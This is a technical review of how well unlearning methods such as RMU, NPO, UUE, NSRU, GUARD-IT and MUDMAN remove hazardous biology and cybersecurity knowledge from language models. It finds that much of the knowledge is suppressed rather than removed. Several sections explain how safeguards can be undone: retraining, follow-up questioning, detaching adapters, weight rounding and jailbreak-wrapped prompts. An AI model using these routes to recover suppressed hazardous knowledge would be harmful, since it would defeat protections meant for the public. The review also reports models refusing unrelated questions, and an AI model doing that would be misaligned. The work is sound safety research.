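For hazardous knowledge, the main evidence that projected edits do less damage than fine-tuning comes from tests on Zephyr-7B, where UUE and NSRU both preserved more general knowledge than RMU. But RMU's scores on this model vary so much between papers that projected edits can look much better, slightly better or worse than RMU, depending on which RMU result is used.

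### RMU's scores in four papers

In the WMDP paper, which introduced RMU in 2024, the method did little visible harm to general performance. When one Zephyr-7B model was trained to forget both hazardous biology and hazardous cybersecurity, its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 7.33 to 7.10. Two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, lost about two points and one point on MMLU, respectively.

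*DUET* (2026) introduces a rival fine-tuning method and tests RMU on Zephyr-7B with and without retain data. The table below compares those results with results from the UUE and NSRU papers, and includes NPO, the fine-tuning method with the bounded forgetting loss. All figures are percentage accuracy after unlearning, and guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

| Paper | RMU: WMDP biology | RMU: MMLU | NPO: WMDP biology | NPO: MMLU |
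|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP paper | 31.2 | 57.1 | not tested | not tested |
| *DUET*, with retain data | 31.9 | 57.2 | 63.2 | 57.6 |
| *DUET*, without retain data | 25.8 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 56.9 |
| *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (UUE) | 40.9 | 42.4 | 48.2 | 44.0 |
| Ju and colleagues (NSRU) | 24.7 | 23.0 | 24.7 | 23.3 |

The unedited model scored 64–65% in biology and 58–61% on MMLU in all four papers, so the starting scores don't explain the differences. NPO's results vary even more than RMU's. NPO had almost no effect in one paper, removed about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing in another, and left the model unusable in a third.

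### Why the scores differ

The RMU models in the NSRU comparison had almost certainly collapsed. After cybersecurity unlearning, RMU and gradient ascent had identical scores on all three tests: 26.57% on WMDP, 22.95% on MMLU and 26.33% on neighbouring subjects. The RMU model trained to forget biology also scored 22.95% on MMLU. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the models' answers still depended on the questions. Each model probably gave the same letter for every question, so its score was the share of questions with that letter as the correct answer. This would also explain the scores below 25%.

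The two RMU runs in *DUET* show one way to cause such a collapse. MMLU accuracy falls to chance without retain data, because nothing keeps the activations for ordinary text from changing. With only 100 retained question-and-answer pairs, the scores nearly match the original ones. Ju and colleagues followed RMU's original protocol, so they probably included the retention term, but a badly balanced one could have a similar effect.

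That balance is easy to get wrong because RMU's settings depend heavily on the model. The constant $c$, which sets how far from zero the random target lies, was 6.5 for Zephyr but 300 for Yi and Mixtral. The weight on the retention term also varied, from 350 for Yi to 1,600 for Mixtral. *The WMDP Benchmark* searched over both constants, the layer and the number of training steps.

The choice of layer may also explain why RMU's effect on MMLU differs between two studies. In the SSPU experiments, which trained layers 1 to 3, RMU reduced Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 68.0% to 26.7%. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025), which used an instruction-tuned version of the same model, RMU lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy by 18.7 points and left MMLU unchanged.

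The RMU scores in the UUE paper follow a different pattern, with less removal than in the original paper and a large but incomplete loss on MMLU. Part of that loss may come from the choice of subjects, because *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* focuses its MMLU measure on subjects close to the forget set. The WMDP paper gives separate scores for four such subjects, and their average fell from 58.9% to 45.8% under RMU. The UUE paper's fall from 60.8% to 42.4% is much closer to that than to the WMDP paper's one-point drop across all subjects. The choice of subjects doesn't explain why biology accuracy stayed as high as 40.9% in the UUE paper, though.

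Unequal tuning is another possible cause. The UUE paper tuned its own method by grid search but used published settings for the baselines where these existed. Ju and colleagues also used recommended settings for the baselines. Published settings can fail after a small change in the data, the software or the number of training steps, which a new search would usually reveal. However, RMU has published settings for this model, so a faithful rerun should have come close to the original result without a search.

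### How much of the advantage survives

The original RMU result is the most credible of the set. *DUET* proposes a rival method, so there was no incentive to make RMU look good, yet its RMU run with retain data came within a point of the original in both biology and MMLU. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies side effects and proposes no unlearning method of its own. It applies RMU to Zephyr-7B and two Llama models, and reports WMDP accuracy of about 30% with general ability at about 52%.

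After biology unlearning, NSRU scores 34 points higher on MMLU than RMU does in the NSRU paper's own run. That advantage disappears when NSRU is compared with the original RMU result, since both methods lower the model's score by about one point. NSRU still removes somewhat more hazardous biology knowledge, with accuracy of 27.3% compared with 31.2% for the original RMU. But NSRU had to remove only one subject from each model, while the original RMU removed two from the same model.

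UUE does worse in the same comparison. Its own paper shows it ahead of RMU by four points in biology and six on MMLU, but the original RMU removed more knowledge than UUE in both biology and cybersecurity. The original RMU also scored eight points higher on MMLU, although that comparison isn't valid if the two papers averaged different subjects. On the four neighbouring subjects, the original RMU averaged 45.8%, slightly below UUE's 48.7%.

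For Yi-34B, the comparison between UUE and RMU depends on RMU's biology score, which the UUE and WMDP papers report differently. Their scores match for the unedited model and for RMU in cybersecurity (29.0%) and on MMLU (70.6%), so the UUE paper probably copied these from the WMDP paper. But for biology after RMU, the UUE paper gives 51.2% and the WMDP paper gives 30.7%. UUE scores 45.2%, which is better (lower) than the first figure and far worse than the second.

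Fine-tuning without a projection can also match NSRU. DUET prompts one model not to answer questions on a topic, then trains a second model to copy the first model's next-token preferences without the prompt. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy to 29.4% in biology and 26.6% in cybersecurity, while MMLU rose by about two and a half points. Like NSRU, it was trained separately for each subject.

These comparisons therefore don't show that projection reduces damage on WMDP. The ablations of UUE and NSRU are better evidence that it helps, but they tested only unlearning of invented authors. Damage also depends on how much is being changed. Full fine-tuning on a few dozen prompts ruined models, whereas FORGE repaired the same models with little damage. AlphaEdit, however, badly damaged Llama 3 8B after several thousand edits.

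### Neighbouring subjects

Even the original RMU result looks less harmless when the MMLU score is split by subject:

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before (%) | After RMU (%) | Yi-34B before (%) | After RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
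| All subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |

Both models lost all measurable knowledge of introductory virology. This barely changes the overall MMLU score because the benchmark has 57 subjects. If each counted equally, Zephyr's losses in virology and computer security would together lower the average by only 0.8 points. The damage was also quite local, since Zephyr's accuracy on the hazardous chemistry questions, which RMU had not targeted, stayed at 45.8%.

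The WMDP paper reports the same problem outside science. When RMU was used to make Zephyr forget two MMLU subjects, international law and professional law, accuracy on them fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy in jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%, while the overall score dropped by four points. When economics was the target instead, econometrics lost only about four points. The damage to a related subject thus depends on the pair, and a good result for one pair is little evidence of how another will fare.

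A projected edit might do better here, and NSRU's average loss of one point in subjects close to biology is encouraging. But a large loss in one subject can be missed in an average over neighbouring subjects, just as it can in an average over all subjects. RMU lowered Zephyr's score by five points in college biology and 26 in virology, so the average depends on which subjects count as neighbours. Ju and colleagues give college biology and genetics as examples of neighbouring subjects. A separate virology score would be the hardest test of NSRU's selectivity.

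### MNEME: looking for side effects inside the model

Subject tests can find damage only in the subjects they cover. MNEME, a method by Kassem and colleagues, instead compares the model's activations before and after the change to find topics whose representation has weakened.

The method uses a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models' activations on the same text with one shared list of features. Each feature has two directions, one for reconstructing the original model's activation and one for the changed model's. If a feature's direction is long for the original model and short for the changed one, unlearning has probably weakened that feature.

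Kassem and colleagues trained a crosscoder with roughly 100,000 features for each of the three RMU models, using layer 14 activations from about 200 million tokens of general text. For each feature, a large language model described what the most strongly activating passages had in common, and a further step reduced the description to a subject label of one or two words. The researchers then compared these labels with the MMLU subjects in which scores had fallen. MNEME's accuracy was 98% on Zephyr-7B, 96% on the smaller Llama and 92% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 47% for random guessing. GPT-4o did much worse when asked to guess the affected subjects from the topic of the unlearning.

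The approach is attractive because it needs neither the forget set nor a list of subjects to test. It could reveal whether a null-space edit has damaged topics missing from the retain sample, where such edits are most dangerous. RMU is the only unlearning method Kassem and colleagues tried it on, so it is not yet known whether a projected edit would leave fewer traces.

The accuracy figures should also be read with caution. For WMDP, Kassem and colleagues don't report how often MNEME flagged unharmed subjects. In another of their experiments, random guessing had a precision of 100%, meaning that every subject it flagged was affected. That is likely only if the test contained few or no unaffected subjects, in which case a method that flagged everything would also score well. The researchers note that MNEME finds correlations and cannot prove that the unlearning caused a particular loss. It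 may also miss changes outside the one layer it reads.

### Refusals, fluency and long answers

*DUET* shows that multiple-choice scores can miss the side effects of unlearning. Its experiments aimed to make Llama-3.2-3B forget the Harry Potter books. After unlearning with one version of NPO, the model scored 60.6% on MMLU, less than a point below the unedited model. But on 100 questions unrelated to Harry Potter, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 84% to 26%.

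The test can miss needless refusals in the same way. In another run, the researchers trained the model to imitate one that had been told "Do not answer any question". Its overlap on unrelated questions dropped to 51%, but its MMLU score was still 60.9%. The UUE and NSRU papers don't test their WMDP models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how vaccines use weakened viruses. Such a test matters more for NSRU, because its training explicitly rewards refusing.

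RMU may have the opposite side effect. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports that models unlearned with RMU refused less often than the original model. If this holds more widely, removing hazardous biology knowledge could make a model more willing to help with other kinds of harm. A developer who tested only on WMDP and MMLU would not notice this.

RMU also reduces fluency, mainly on the topics it targets. In Easley and Farquhar's tests, RMU left Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score and its predictions on harmless computing questions almost unchanged, but the model's answers to the cybersecurity questions often contained nonsense. Such answers give a malicious user no help, but a student who asks a harmless virology question may also get one and not realise why.

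Gradient difference had the opposite effect in the same experiments. It raised Gemma's MMLU score by 0.9 points, but it also raised the model's average loss per token on answers to harmless computing questions by 1.9. This is a nearly sevenfold rise in perplexity, so the model became much worse at the kind of writing that unlearning was meant to preserve.

The largest gap in the evidence is on long answers. RMU's small loss on MT-Bench suggests that it leaves ordinary writing mostly intact, but the UUE and NSRU papers report no comparable score for their WMDP models. An edit that slightly disturbs each token could leave a one-letter answer correct and still disrupt an explanation several paragraphs long.

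### The ideal score on WMDP-Cyber is above 25%

Papers usually treat 25% as the ideal WMDP score after unlearning, but that is right only if every question tests hazardous knowledge. Easley and Farquhar judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions harmless. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks which program compresses files.

A model that had lost only hazardous knowledge would guess on the other 108 questions and still answer the harmless ones as well as before. Gemma 2 9B originally answered 58% of the whole test correctly. If it did equally well on the harmless questions, its ideal score would be

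$$\frac{0.25\times108 + 0.58\times20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

This is probably too low, because the harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest. If the model knew the answers to all the harmless questions, the ideal score would be 37%. For Zephyr-7B, which starts at 44%, the same calculation gives a range of 28% to 37%.

The proportion of harmless questions is uncertain because it comes from a small sample and depends on the researchers' judgement of what is dangerous. They did not estimate it for biology. Even so, the correction changes how to read the cybersecurity results. The original RMU result (28.2%) and NSRU's (27.7%) are about as low as Zephyr's score should go. UUE's 33.8% may be closer to the ideal than a target of 25% makes it seem. A score of 25% or less suggests that the model has also lost basic computing knowledge, or that its answers no longer depend on the questions.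 Ju and colleagues mark the scores closest to 25% as the best, which favours collapsed models.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

None of these studies puts equal effort into tuning projected edits and fine-tuning. The bias sometimes favours fine-tuning, as in the GONE experiments, where Dahal and colleagues tuned only the fine-tuning methods.

A fair comparison would begin by reproducing a published baseline. If RMU on Zephyr-7B doesn't score near 31% in biology and 57% on MMLU, the experimenters should find out why before testing anything else. They would then give each method the same number of trial runs and choose its settings using questions that don't appear in the final test.

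All methods would also need the same model, forget set and retain set. A method that computes its projection from 100,000 texts has an advantage over one that uses 100 retained answers, even if projection itself doesn't help. Similarly, NSRU trains on a carefully written safe reply for each question and RMU doesn't, so a difference between them may come from the replies. The most direct test would therefore run one method on WMDP with and without its projection, tuning each version separately. Reusing the projected version's settings would put the other at a disadvantage, because an unconstrained update may need a smaller step or a stronger retention loss.

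The amount of forgetting also has to match across methods. Nearly every method can preserve more general knowledge by removing less hazardous knowledge, so a single pair of scores shows only one point on that trade-off curve. Experimenters could plot the whole curve for each method, or hold one of the two scores fixed, as Xiao and colleagues did with utility. They would also need to repeat each run with different random seeds, since many of the differences between methods are only a few points.

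Comparisons should use the same tests in the same format for every model and report separate scores for subjects such as virology and computer security. The tests should include harmless requests that sound dangerous and questions that need long written answers.

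## Whether the knowledge is removed or suppressed

A model can score near chance on WMDP and keep its general ability without any change to its original weights. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) showed this with GUARD-IT, the system they built in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. A small separate model turns each question into a vector, which GUARD-IT compares with clusters of texts from the forget set. If the question is close enough to a cluster, GUARD-IT rotates the main model's activations at one early layer away from the direction typical of those texts. It leaves the activations for all other questions unchanged.

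On Zephyr-7B, GUARD-IT lowered accuracy on WMDP-Cyber from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. NSRU, which trains new weights, reached 27.7% on WMDP-Cyber with a similarly small drop in MMLU. But GUARD-IT removes nothing. Turani and colleagues say that the content stays in the parameters and that deleting the stored vectors restores the original model. A low WMDP score is therefore not evidence of removal, even when the MMLU score is intact, and neither is passing any other test that GUARD-IT passes.

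### What each test can show

The table runs from the weakest evidence of removal to the strongest:

| Test | What a good result shows | Why the knowledge may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | The model doesn't pick the right answer in one format | GUARD-IT passes with its weights unchanged |
| Membership inference | A particular text no longer looks like training data | The model may know the fact from another text |
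| Rephrased and follow-up questions | The effect doesn't depend on exact wording | The model may still know the answer but be unable to use it |
| Extraction of the old answer | The original words have become improbable | Outputs can change while the weights keep the fact |
| Probes of activations | A simple classifier can't find the fact at that layer | The weights may hold what the activations no longer show |
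| Recovery after further training | Moderate retraining doesn't bring the knowledge back | Better retraining might |

Membership inference estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider this the wrong question when the concern is misuse, because it doesn't measure whether the model knows a particular fact. Unlearning can also push the scores below chance, which is 0.5. Before unlearning, five such tests scored near 1.00 at separating the TOFU texts to be forgotten from new ones. With GUARD-IT, four of the five fell to about 0.25, so an attacker who reversed the decision rule would score about 0.75. The UUE paper treats its own membership result only as supplementary evidence.

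Follow-up questions reveal more about whether the knowledge remains. Pan and Wang unlearned hazardous biology in two models and then told each model which of its answers were wrong. In one version of the test, they also removed the wrong option, so the model had to choose among the other three. A model that guessed at random would get 25% right on the first try and a third of the remaining questions right on the second, for a total of 50%.

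| Model | Method | First try (%) | After the second try (%) | Second-try accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | unedited | 66.9 | 83.1 | 48.9 |
| | Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 75.7 | 67.5 |
| | NPO | 24.9 | 70.2 | 60.3 |
| | RMU | 26.9 | 53.8 | 36.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | unedited | 62.8 | 81.9 | 51.4 |
| | Gradient ascent | 24.9 | 71.6 | 62.2 |
| | NPO | 24.7 | 69.2 | 59.1 |
| | RMU | 32.1 | 55.8 | 34.9 |

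After gradient ascent or NPO, the models did better on their second try than the unedited models. That makes sense if the unedited models mostly failed on questions whose answers they had never learned, while the unlearned models also failed on questions whose answers they had learned. Several of the unlearned models have identical first-try scores, 24.90% or 24.98%, so each probably gave the same letter for nearly every question. Once that letter was removed, they could still rank the remaining options well.

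A gentler prompt also recovered knowledge in some cases. When Pan and Wang asked the Llama model trained with NPO and a retention loss to reconsider, without saying that it was wrong, its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 52.8%. An earlier conversation about unrelated subjects also brought back part of the knowledge in the Llama models.

RMU held up much better. Pan and Wang attribute this to rigidity, because the RMU version of Llama changed only 18% of its wrong answers when told to correct them, compared with almost 100% for the unedited model. But rigidity doesn't explain the results in the table, where the model had to pick a new option and still did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. RMU made the knowledge hard to reach by questioning, but this doesn't show that the knowledge was gone.

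Extraction tests measure how probable the original answer remains even if the model writes something else, so they can detect when a model refuses to give an answer it could still produce. Turani and colleagues kept GUARD-IT's question filter but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. On the task of forgetting 1% of TOFU's fictional authors, overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.80 with the instruction and 0.50 with the rotation. The rotation also gave a forget quality of 0.77, so TOFU's test could not distinguish the outputs from those of a model never trained on these authors. But the weights still held everything the model had learned about them. NSRU's extraction score of zero likewise describes the model's outputs and does not show whether the knowledge remains in its weights.

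Probes usually examine a model's activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little hazardous knowledge in RMU models, although well-chosen prompts can still bring it out. Probing the weights directly, as in the toxicity measurements for DINM, avoids this problem but detects only what resembles the probe's direction.

### Recovery after further training

Retraining is a flawed test of whether knowledge was removed, because it can teach the model the facts again. Counting the steps until accuracy returns doesn't solve this, since it is unclear how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

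Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by using facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearn all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the last fifth. If accuracy on the last fifth returns, those facts must still have been in the weights. Their definition of removal is correspondingly strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

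$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, the weights must give no clue to which answer is correct.

They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, allowing accuracy on retained material to fall by at most 5%. They then retrained the models on 628 questions and tested them on another 157. On historical dates, MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge they recovered, because guessing already scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, 88% of that would be about 53%, or four fifths of its lead over guessing.

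Even when Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining recovered the dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the version of Zephyr-7B that the WMDP researchers had unlearned with RMU. So although RMU had small side effects on that model, it suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it.

Facts taught in a short, late round of training were harder to recover. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays and then unlearned them with gradient difference or random wrong answers. Retraining brought accuracy to less than 35% of the original model's, not far above guessing. They tried only one such dataset, but the result suggests that TOFU, whose fictional authors are also introduced late in training, overstates how thoroughly a method would remove hazardous knowledge. Much of the evidence for UUE and NSRU comes from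 TOFU.

Even this test can miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also requires knowledge that can be divided into separate facts, so it can't cover a general skill such as programming.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show more cleanly that outputs can mislead about whether knowledge has been removed. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions, including on Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. When both models were trained on Korean again, the copy learned it much faster than the English-only model. The same happened with multiplication and division in models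 that could already add and subtract. TOFU's forget quality score rises with this kind of resemblance to a model without the knowledge.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, designed a method specifically to resist retraining. They suspect that ordinary unlearning leaves the unwanted circuits dormant, at which point gradients can no longer find them. MUDMAN therefore trains a copy of the model on the forget set, which wakes those circuits, and takes the unlearning gradient from the copy. It also rescales the gradient so that unlearning doesn't slow down, and it blocks any change to a single weight that would harm retained text:

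$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $g_u$ is the unlearning gradient for that weight, and $g_r$ is the gradient of the loss on retained text. The mask has the same purpose as a null-space projection, but it selects individual weights instead of input directions.

After retraining on biology text, a model without any unlearning scored 43.5% on WMDP biology. MUDMAN kept the score lower while reducing MMLU by at most one point. Sondej and colleagues report a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method with the same aim, and most of the improvement came from the mask. The comparison is limited because they left out TAR's first stage, tested models no larger than one billion parameters, and tuned each method against the same kind of retraining they used to evaluate it. They also say it is unsettled whether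 MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover, and suggest using Deeb and Roger's test to find out.

Sondej and colleagues found that the second MLP matrices and the query and key matrices of the attention blocks were poor places to unlearn, because changing them did a lot of general damage and contributed little to forgetting. The first MLP matrices worked best. They think this is because only those matrices can switch a neuron off, after which gradients no longer update the weights on either side of it. Of the projected edits, AlphaEdit changes the second MLP matrix, UUE transforms that matrix's output, and NSRU trains the query and key matrices along with two others. SSPU, by contrast, trains the first MLP matrices. The ranking may not fully apply to projected edits, because a projection might limit the general damage.

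Papers mainly about defeating safeguards report similar results. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), several hundred or fewer steps of further training consistently undo existing protections.

### What projected edits leave in place

UUE leaves the knowledge in the model, which is clear without a recovery test because the edit sits in a detachable adapter. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* notes that removing the adapter restores the block's original computation, so anyone who has the model's files has the hazardous knowledge in full. NSRU has the same weakness if a developer distributes its LoRA matrices separately. The gates in Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, also leave the original weights frozen. They turn down selected MLP neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that other parts of the network may represent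 the same knowledge.

A developer could merge UUE's adapter into the MLP matrix in front of it, giving $(I+E)W_{\text{out}}$. This would make the original harder to get at, but it would rarely destroy anything, because multiplication by an invertible matrix can be undone. For a single forget token with output $h$, target $-a$ and projection matrix $N$,

$$\det(I+E) = \frac{\lambda - (Nh)\cdot a}{\lambda + \lVert Nh\rVert^2}$$

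The matrix is invertible unless this determinant is zero, which requires $(Nh)\cdot a$ to equal $\lambda$ exactly. Otherwise, applying the inverse to the merged weights recovers the old ones.

AlphaEdit and SSPU change the weights themselves, so the adapter argument doesn't apply to them. But AlphaEdit, UUE and NSRU share another limit, which follows from the projection. Take NSRU, and let $P$ be the projection onto the retain subspace and $P^{\perp}$ the projection onto everything else. Since $h = Ph + P^{\perp}h$, the edited layer computes

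$$W'h = W\,Ph + \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)P^{\perp}h$$

Training changes only the second term. Whatever the hazardous activation encodes in $Ph$ passes through the matrix exactly as before.

Suppose activations have two entries, retained text uses only the first, and $W$ copies its input. Two hazardous questions produce $(3,1)$ and $(5,1)$. Any projected update adds the same vector to both outputs, so they still differ by $(2,0)$, as they did before the edit. If the questions produce $(3,1)$ and $(3,2)$ instead, an update can cancel the second entry and make the outputs identical. The edit can erase the distinction between two questions only if their activations differ in directions that retained text doesn't use.

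For hazardous biology, the protected part probably includes much of what dangerous and harmless texts share, such as which virus a question is about. A detail found only in dangerous texts may lie in the free part. Ju and colleagues call the squared length of $P^{\perp}h$ the null-space energy and show that, to a first approximation, training can still steer the model's behaviour on any text where this energy isn't zero. But an edit that acts on only a small free component may be enough to change an answer while most of the activation passes through unaltered. Measuring the null-space energy on hazardous text would show how much of the signal the edit can affect.

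The model may still be unable to answer the question. Later layers combine the changed and unchanged parts nonlinearly, so changes in one part can make the other unusable. Successive edits can also remove information that a single edit would leave. An edit to layer 17 alters the activation that enters layer 18, which may move information from a protected direction into a free one, where the next edit can delete it. NSRU edits 16 consecutive layers, so the limit at each layer doesn't guarantee a limit on the whole network.

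Erasing a signal in an edited layer doesn't erase it from the model. Each block adds its output to an activation that already contains the outputs of earlier layers, and that activation bypasses the edited matrix. The edit also leaves the weights of those earlier layers unchanged.

Deeb and Roger deliberately tested a similar arrangement. They trained invented birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. Like NSRU, the unlearning step left the first half of the network unchanged, but it used no projection.

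### Recovery tests of null-space methods

The papers on UUE, NSRU and SSPU do not test whether retraining restores the unlearned knowledge, although Ju and colleagues cite such recovery as a known weakness of unlearning. Two other studies did retrain models after a null-space edit. Ronchetti's retraining test is uninformative because the projected edit had removed almost no knowledge.

The *LACUNA* result is more informative. Models edited with AlphaEdit to forget email addresses leaked them after training on other people's details. Different people's addresses are mostly unrelated, so the test resembles Deeb and Roger's, and the leak suggests that the addresses were suppressed rather than removed. However, the test's design put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage.

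For hazardous knowledge, the most useful missing experiment is to run Deeb and Roger's test on NSRU's biology model, retraining it on some facts and testing it on unrelated ones. Repeating the whole procedure without the projection would also show whether protecting the retain subspace makes recovery easier.

A check that takes less compute would be to compress the edited model. Developers often round weights to fewer bits to save memory, and Turani and colleagues point out that this can partly undo unlearning because rounding wipes out small changes to the weights. Knowledge could then return without anyone trying to recover it.

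### Filtering the training data

A model can't reveal knowledge it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them filtered out text related to biological threats. They took key terms from the biology papers that WMDP supplies as a forget set. The strict filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the final phase. A milder version passed the flagged documents in the final phase to a small classifier and removed 5.0% of that phase's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

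The filtered models had little of the hazardous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. As the WMDP researchers said, further training can in principle restore filtered knowledge, but this takes far more effort than reviving suppressed knowledge.

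Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that a user pastes into the prompt or that a search tool finds. Circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles activations on harmful text much as RMU does, partly prevents this. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it relevant text.

The experiment also does not show how filtering works at larger scales. The unfiltered model answered only about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains. The filter is designed to remove too much rather than too little, so it probably removes a good deal of harmless biology too. A developer who has already trained a model would have to retrain it from scratch to use this method.

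### Distilling the edited model into a new one

Lee and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, to leave suppressed knowledge behind in the old weights. In the Korean experiment, they also trained a randomly initialised model to copy the English-only model's predictions. It behaved like the copy that started from the bilingual model's weights, but it relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

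In practice, nobody has a perfect model to copy, so the researchers first suppressed the unwanted ability with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. Distilling the suppressed model into a fresh one made relearning much slower in every case, and sometimes nearly as slow as after perfect data filtering. Distillation worked less well when the first step had suppressed the ability poorly or damaged other skills. In the arithmetic test, which aimed to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division, accuracy after RMU was 62% on the first pair and 6.8% on the second. The uncertainty method scored 80% and 1.3%, and its distilled model was more robust to relearning.

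Training a new model from scratch is expensive. A variant called UNDO therefore starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from random weights. More damage costs more computing power to repair but leaves less to recover. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing power needed for retraining, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It also made unlearning on WMDP more robust.

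A projected edit could be a good first step here, because the suppressed model only has to behave well and a projection is meant to preserve ordinary behaviour. The main uncertainty is how much benign and hazardous virology overlap. They are much harder to separate than English and Korean, and a student that copies good answers about ordinary virology may also pick up some hazardous knowledge.

### When suppression is enough

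Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removing the knowledge. If a developer keeps the weights private, making the knowledge hard enough to reach may suffice. They still prefer to aim for removal because developers tend to overestimate how well a model withstands adversarial prompts.

Turani and colleagues recommend GUARD-IT only for models that a company serves without releasing the weights. Because GUARD-IT changes nothing permanently, the company can inspect each removal and reverse any that causes trouble. Preparing a removal took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one GPU. UUE's detachable adapter offers the same flexibility. A projected edit for a private model therefore has to compete with methods that need no training.

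Suppression can fail even when the weights are private. GUARD-IT detected 86% of the questions about forgotten TOFU authors, and 74% when the researchers wrapped them in text designed to get around safeguards. It passed the questions it missed to the unmodified model. Pan and Wang's follow-up questions showed that ordinary conversation is also a risk. A company that relies on suppression would need to measure how often the knowledge surfaces over long exchanges. The UUE and NSRU papers test their models on single questions. The company would also depend on the weights never leaking.
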